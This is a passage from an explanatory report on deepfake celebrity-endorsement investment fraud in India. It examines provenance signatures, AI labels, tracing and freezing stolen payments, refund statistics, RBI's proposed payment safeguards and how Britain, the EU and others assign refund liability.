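No platform in the Washington Post's test kept the provenance record, which is the case in the first row. In that case, a missing signature doesn't help identify a fake, because genuine clips have lost theirs too.

Even in the last row, viewers would have to know that BSE signs its videos and remember to look for the badge. I4C or SEBI could teach people to do this, but a video without the badge will look ordinary to anyone who has never heard of it. Most viewers would probably not notice a missing badge, at least until badges were as common as the padlock symbol in web browsers. A fraudster could also draw an imitation badge on the picture. An experiment could test whether investors notice a missing badge by showing them clips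 with and without it, and telling only half of them what it means.

Asking the public to distrust unsigned videos would be unfair to people such as a small-town journalist whose phone doesn't sign them. In its guide, C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, because signing is optional and the group doesn't want unsigned media to become second-class. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that missing provenance data can itself count against content. This objection is much weaker if the rule covers only an exchange's own announcements, since an exchange can easily afford to sign them.

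Platforms could check for missing signatures instead. If facial recognition found Ramamurthy in an investment advertisement and the file had no BSE signature, the platform could hold the advertisement until someone reviewed it. Real news footage would sometimes trigger the rule, but few honest advertisers need to use an exchange chief's face. Fact-checkers could also compare a fake with the signed original to quickly show which words someone had replaced.

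### Do labels change what people believe?

Research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake, the Washington Post reported. But Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with deepfake confessions showed that a video can still influence people who know it is fake.

A viewer who sees the label "AI-generated" on a video of a minister promoting an investment might be more careful, or might assume that the government used AI to make a real advertisement. The label describes how someone made the video, not whether the offer is fraudulent. A label such as "this person did not say this" would be more useful, but a platform would need to know much more to apply it.

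When only some AI-generated videos are labelled, people may take the lack of a label as a sign that a video is real. Browser warnings carry the same "implied truth" risk. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist, told Indicator that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust", IPTC reported.

Labelling only some AI videos could help a fraudster. Suppose 10,000 videos include 1,000 harmless AI clips and 100 scam deepfakes. A platform labels 67 percent of the harmless clips, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in Indicator's audit, but none of the scams, because their makers used software that adds no mark. The share of AI videos among the unlabelled ones falls from 11 percent to less than 5 percent, which gives viewers good reason to trust unlabelled videos more. But all the scams are in that group, and their share of it rises slightly, from 1 percent to 1.07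 percent.

It is hard to say how much money this would cost investors, because the evidence on labels comes from other kinds of content. A useful experiment would compare how many people click on an unlabeled fake investment offer when some harmless AI videos in their feed are labeled and when none are.

Labels are a poor remedy for scam advertisements, because a platform with enough evidence to label the finance minister in an investment advertisement as fake also has enough to take the advertisement down.

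## Can the money be stopped or recovered after the victim has been deceived?

Banks and police can often stop part of a stolen payment if the victim reports it within hours. Most investment fraud victims don't report it that soon because they still believe their investment is real. India's reporting system had held back about ₹11,158 crore (roughly $1.2 billion) by the end of June 2026, but victims have got back far less. Nobody publishes a complete national total of refunds. The Reserve Bank of India will require banks to compensate some small losses from January 2027, but all 13 known Indian victims of fake endorsements lost too much to qualify.

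### Where the money goes

Criminals now rarely take over a customer's account, according to RBI's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026). In most frauds, the victim makes the payment. Bankers call this an authorised push payment, and it passes the usual security checks because the account holder has entered the correct PIN.

Suppose a victim sends ₹5 lakh to a fake trading platform by bank transfer. The money then typically moves like this:

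1. It reaches a mule account within seconds. Indian investigators call this a "layer 1" account.
2. Whoever controls that account splits the money, perhaps into five transfers of ₹1 lakh to accounts at other banks. The people who control those accounts split it again.
3. At the end of the chain, someone withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency, which they can send abroad.

One bank can stop the money while it is still in the first account. After it has been split twice, it might be spread across 20 accounts at a dozen banks, with ₹25,000 in each. Once someone withdraws it as cash, banks can no longer freeze it.

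### Why the first hours matter

A victim who calls the 1930 helpline or uses the national website alerts the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System, which I4C has run since 2021. The system connects police directly to banks so that they can trace the money from account to account and place a hold on whatever remains, according to a government reply to Parliament in TaxGuru's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026). More than 700 banks, payment firms, digital wallets and online shops have joined, according to Kumar and Kumar's (2026) analysis for the non-profit CyberPeace, *India’s Cybercrime Surge Signals a Growing Digital Security Challenge*. Cryptocurrency exchanges joined after the Home Ministry issued a new procedure in January 2026, which should help close one of the main routes for moving stolen money out of reach.

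RBI calls this early period the "golden hour". The system suits frauds that victims notice quickly, such as a payment to a caller posing as a police officer, but is poorly suited to investment fraud. The man in Kozhikode made 30 transfers over 17 months, so most of his money had been gone for months by the time he went to the police.

An invented example shows how paying in instalments can reduce the amount held. Suppose banks can hold 60 percent of a payment reported the same day, and nothing after a week. Someone who loses ₹10 lakh in one payment and reports it that evening would have ₹6 lakh held. Someone who loses the same amount in ten equal payments, three weeks apart, and reports them on the day of the last one would have ₹60,000 held.

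The published totals don't separate investment fraud from other types, but the share held is probably lower for investment fraud than for the rest.

### "Saved", declined and returned

Officials publish large figures for the money their systems protect. A payment can have three outcomes, and each has its own total.

| Measure | What it counts | National total |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | Money that left the victim's account and that a bank then held | ₹8,189 crore from 2021 to the end of 2025, ₹11,158 crore by June 2026 |
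| Declined | Payments that banks refused because of I4C's registry of suspects | ₹9,055 crore from September 2024 to the end of 2025, ₹25,698 crore by mid-2026 |
| Returned | Money that victims got back | ₹167 crore by about the end of 2025, apparently an incomplete count |

The 2025 totals for the first two measures come from Free Press Journal, the 2026 totals from Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud*, and the refund figures from Kumar and Kumar.

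Banks held ₹8,189 crore of the money reported lost to cyber fraud between 2021 and 2025, according to NDTV's *Rs 8,189 Crore Saved From Being Stolen In Cyber Frauds From 2021-25* (2026). That is roughly 15 percent of the total, which was about ₹56,100 crore based on the yearly figures in RBI's paper. The NDTV article reports 23.61 lakh complaints, so banks held an average of about ₹35,000 per complaint. The average investment complaint in 2025 involved about ₹1.7 lakh.

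The rate seems to be improving. In the first half of 2026 the "saved" total grew by ₹2,969 crore, or 29 percent of the ₹10,178 crore victims reported losing in those months. The true rate is probably a little lower, because early loss totals tend to grow as officials update them. If this total grows as much as the 2025 total did between January and February, the rate will fall to 26 percent.

Banks can decline payments using a registry of phone numbers, accounts and other details linked to suspected fraudsters. By mid-2026 banks had supplied 30.5 lakh entries, and I4C had identified 32.1 lakh layer 1 mule accounts. The value of declined payments grew by about ₹16,600 crore in six months, which is more than victims reported losing to all cyber fraud in that time. This figure can't be a measure of losses prevented, because it counts repeated attempts to send the same money. If a victim tries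 to send ₹5 lakh to three listed accounts in turn and then succeeds with an unlisted fourth, the total rises by ₹15 lakh and the victim still loses ₹5 lakh. Some of the declined payments may also have been legitimate.

Victims have been refunded ₹167 crore, only about 0.3 percent of reported losses. Kumar and Kumar write that victims get back about 2.18 percent of reported losses, but they also attach that percentage to the ₹167 crore, which would make the total about ₹7,660 crore. That is close to what the reporting system had "saved" in December 2025. ThePrint gives ₹7,130 crore from a parliamentary reply that month, and the year-end figure was ₹8,189 crore. The 2.18 percent therefore seems to be a share of the money held.

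But the national figure of ₹167 crore is almost certainly too low. Telangana alone refunded ₹183.92 crore to 17,912 victims in 2024, according to Telangana Today, mostly through Lok Adalats, courts that settle disputes quickly by agreement. The national count must therefore leave out some kinds of refund. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, victims would have recovered only about 3 percent of what they reported losing.

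RBI told the government that it keeps no data on the money frozen, recovered or refunded. Banks report frauds to RBI, but for the year to March 2026 they listed only 5,997 card and internet frauds worth ₹36 crore, a tiny fraction of what victims reported to the police. These reports probably leave out most payments that customers authorised.

### From a frozen account to a refund

Freezing money is much quicker than returning it, because someone first has to establish whose it is. A single mule account may contain money from dozens of victims. Until recently, most victims needed a court order to get their money back, and Gujarat Samachar's *Cybercrime in India* reported that ₹1,600 crore was stuck in frozen accounts. Some victims alleged that people had asked them for 10 to 30 percent of the money to release it. It would have been hard for them to tell whether a corrupt official or a "recovery"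 scammer was asking, since the fake lawyers in the "Scam Empire" leak also asked for 10 percent.

In April 2026 India's Home Ministry opened an online Money Restoration Module to speed up refunds. If a bank is holding up to ₹50,000 in one account, the victim no longer needs a court order or a formal police case to get it back, according to Free Press Journal. The victim must have reported the fraud through the 1930 helpline or the national portal, and the module can't refund money that the fraudsters have already withdrawn.

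In early results from Mumbai, police had returned 22 percent of the money they held. Over two months they held ₹18.27 crore in 24,860 cases and found that ₹16.18 crore of it could go back to victims. They had returned ₹3.97 crore, Free Press Journal reported. The refunds went to 6,096 people and averaged about ₹6,500 each, so police seem to be clearing small cases first. The share returned should rise as they work through the rest.

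Meanwhile, police opened 55,484 formal criminal cases in 2025, down from 66,370 in 2024, although complaints rose from 22.68 lakh to 28.15 lakh. Home Ministry sources told ThePrint that banks and police were blocking funds before complaints became formal cases. This may well be true of small frauds, but reported losses barely changed, so police had about as much stolen money to investigate and opened 16 percent fewer cases. Refunds help victims but do not affect the people who recruit mules. The new module rightly spares victims of small frauds the paperwork, but it will probably reduce the number of cases further.

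### Stopping the payment before it leaves

Because so little money is recovered, it makes sense to act before the payment. Indian banks already let customers look up the name on an account before sending money. This catches typing errors and crude impostors, but a mule account is in a real person's name, and a caller can claim that person is the firm's "collection agent". SEBI's validated UPI handles are a stronger check for payments to registered brokers.

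Banks can also assess the receiving account. RBI's innovation arm built MuleHunter.AI in 2024 to find mule accounts, and RBI is working on a platform that would give the payer's bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment goes through. The telecoms department grades suspicious phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk, according to PIB's *Curbing Cyber Frauds in Digital India* (2025). There seem to be no public figures on how many mule accounts these tools miss or how many honest customers they flag.

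RBI's paper proposed four further safeguards. The RBI was still exploring them on 1 December 2026, according to Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026). The Kozhikode case is a useful test of these safeguards because the man was 63 and his transfers averaged ₹4.7 lakh.

| Proposal | How it would work | In the Kozhikode case |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour delay | Transfers of ₹10,000 or more wait an hour, and the payer can cancel | About 30 pauses, or none if the callers persuaded him to exempt the recipients |
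| Trusted person | Someone the customer chooses must approve transfers above ₹50,000; compulsory from age 70 and for people with disabilities | No effect unless he had opted in |
| Limit on incoming money | An account can receive up to ₹25 lakh a year unless the bank has checked that the holder needs more | The fraudsters would have needed at least three accounts, because his payments ran into a second year |
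| Kill switch | The customer can turn off all digital payments at once | No effect until he realised it was a fraud |

The delay would cover nearly all the money lost to reported fraud, since transfers above ₹10,000 make up about 45 percent of reported cases and 98.5 percent of their value. RBI mainly argues that a pause breaks the fraudster's psychological hold over a panicking victim. That is persuasive for a victim on the phone to a fake police officer, but an investor who trusts a friendly adviser isn't panicking, and an hour's wait probably wouldn't change their mind. RBI acknowledges that fraudsters may also talk victims into exempting a payee from the delay.

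The trusted-person rule looks more promising for fake endorsements. At least three of the 13 known victims were over 70, and together they lost about ₹2.8 crore, almost 30 percent of the total. A son or daughter who hasn't spent months talking to the adviser would be much more likely to recognise the fraud. The rule is also the most intrusive of the four, because it gives a person with no legal claim on the account a veto over how its owner spends the money. In Ireland's milder version, the bank may contact the trusted person if it suspects fraud, but that person has no power to make decisions. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) raises similar concerns about autonomy and convenience.

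The limit on incoming money is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the victim's state of mind. Money above the limit would stay frozen for up to 30 days, and the bank would send it back if the account holder couldn't explain it. Fraudsters could still spread the money across more accounts, but they would have to find and pay for those accounts. Students, small traders and people who sell a family flat would also have to produce documents.

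Other countries leave more to the bank's judgement. British payment firms can hold a transfer for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's banks impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as setting up digital banking on a new phone or paying someone for the first time.

Bank staff can sometimes stop a fraud that software can't, because they can ask what a payment is for and listen to the answer. Manorama News reported that in the Vadakara case of November 2026, bank officials stopped the elderly couple from losing more than the ₹3 lakh they had already paid. But staff can question a customer only if the customer comes to the branch or the bank calls before sending the money, and most digital payments involve neither.

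### Deepfakes that open bank accounts

Fraudsters may also use deepfakes to open the mule accounts. On 10 June 2026, I4C warned that criminals could use deepfakes to pass the video identity checks that banks and payment firms use to verify new customers. Applicants often have to blink, turn their head or speak to prove that a live person is on camera.

The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026) describes how fraudsters use deepfakes to get past banks' identity checks. A fraudster approaches someone through a job portal, a dating site or a messaging app and persuades them to join a video call, during which they make the movements that an identity check requires. The fraudster uses the recording to generate a moving replica of the person's face, sometimes with a matching voice, and shows it to the bank's software. If it works, the fraudster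 can open an account in the person's name without their knowledge, or get into one they already have.

This is a separate way AI could increase investment fraud, since it works even if the victim never sees a fake celebrity. It would also hamper the police, because the account leads them to another victim. But the advisory gives no number of accounts opened this way, and it adds that its references to identity checks "do not imply vulnerabilities or compromise" of any particular service, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). Fraudsters can still easily rent a real person's account instead.

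Banks can defend themselves against such fakes better than social media platforms can, because they control the camera session, can ask for an unexpected movement, and can require a suspicious applicant to visit a branch. I4C advised firms to add deepfake detection and the public to lock their biometric data where they can.

### Who bears the loss

When the money can't be recovered, the victim bears the loss unless someone else has to refund it, and Britain has gone furthest in making banks do so. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most customers tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it split the refund equally, so a bank that hosts a mule account can lose up to £42,500 on a single claim.

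| Place | Does a victim who willingly paid a fake investment firm get a refund? | What must online platforms pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Usually, up to £85,000 | Nothing under this rule |
| EU (deal of November 2025) | If the payment firm failed to have proper fraud prevention in place | The payment firm's refund costs, if the platform knew of the scam content and left it up |
| Australia (law of February 2025) | Only if a bank, telecoms firm or platform failed in its legal duties | Fines and compensation if it failed in its duties |
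| Singapore | No general right; the shared liability scheme covers phishing | Nothing under that scheme |
| India (from January 2027) | Probably not | Nothing under this rule |

In the first three months of Britain's reimbursement rule, victims got back more than four-fifths of the money it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule. This shows that banks are paying, but not that fraud has fallen. The rule excludes transfers abroad and money that victims first move to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. Investment fraudsters can therefore avoid it by asking for cryptocurrency, as many already do.

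The EU deal addresses fake endorsements most directly. A platform that ignores a report of a scam advertisement could have to reimburse a bank that has refunded the victim. Financial advertisers would also have to prove to very large platforms that they are licensed. But the platform pays only if the bank has refunded the victim, and under the EU rules victims have the clearest right to a refund if they paid a fraudster posing as their own bank. Someone deceived by a fake minister would have to show that the bank's fraud prevention was inadequate.

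RBI's new rules are much narrower. RBI (2026) issued them for every type of bank, and they cover payments from 1 January 2027. *Rural Co-operative Banks – Responsible Business Conduct* (RBI, 2026) defines a fraudulent transaction as one made with stolen credentials, one the customer didn't authorise, or one the customer approved "under coercion or duress". A person who willingly sends money to a platform that the finance minister seems to recommend doesn't appear to fit any of these categories.

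Even victims covered by the rules can claim little. Customers whose own negligence contributed to the fraud can claim 85 percent of a loss of up to ₹50,000, capped at ₹25,000, once in a lifetime. They must report the fraud within five days to both their bank and the national portal or helpline. The scheme lasts one year. The smallest loss among the 13 known cases was ₹3 lakh, six times the ₹50,000 limit. A victim who stopped after the usual first payment of ₹21,000 could get ₹17,850, if a bank accepted that the rules covered them.

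The compensation scheme will help many victims but cover very little of the money lost. According to TaxGuru (2026), RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra has said that nearly 65 percent of digital frauds involve less than ₹50,000, but nearly 92 percent of the money reported lost is in transactions above that amount. RBI pays most of the compensation, and the two banks involved in a domestic case pay at most ₹2,941 each, which gives the bank with the mule account almost no reason to look harder for other mule accounts.

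Banks object to paying more because of the cost. If they refunded all of the roughly ₹17,100 crore reported lost to investment fraud in 2025, other customers would eventually pay through higher charges. Banks might also close the accounts of poorer customers who look like money mules.

The moral hazard objection to refunds is that people who expect one will take less care, and that some will invent frauds with a friend's help. Invented claims are a real risk, but people seem less likely to knowingly gamble their savings on a platform because they might get some of the money back months later. Refund rules also remove a moral hazard for banks, which have little reason to spend money on preventing fraud if they never pay for it. No experiment seems to have measured either effect for investment fraud.

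Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for up to 30 days at a time if they reasonably believe that the person is about to pay a scammer. The person can still draw money for living costs. This would have helped someone like the Kozhikode man if a relative or a bank employee had noticed and told the police. It also lets the state stop adults from spending their own money on what they insist is a good investment, and sometimes they will be right. The police are supposed to use the power only after persuasion has failed. With that limit the power is sensible, because a mistaken order only delays a payment, while a completed fraud usually can't be reversed.
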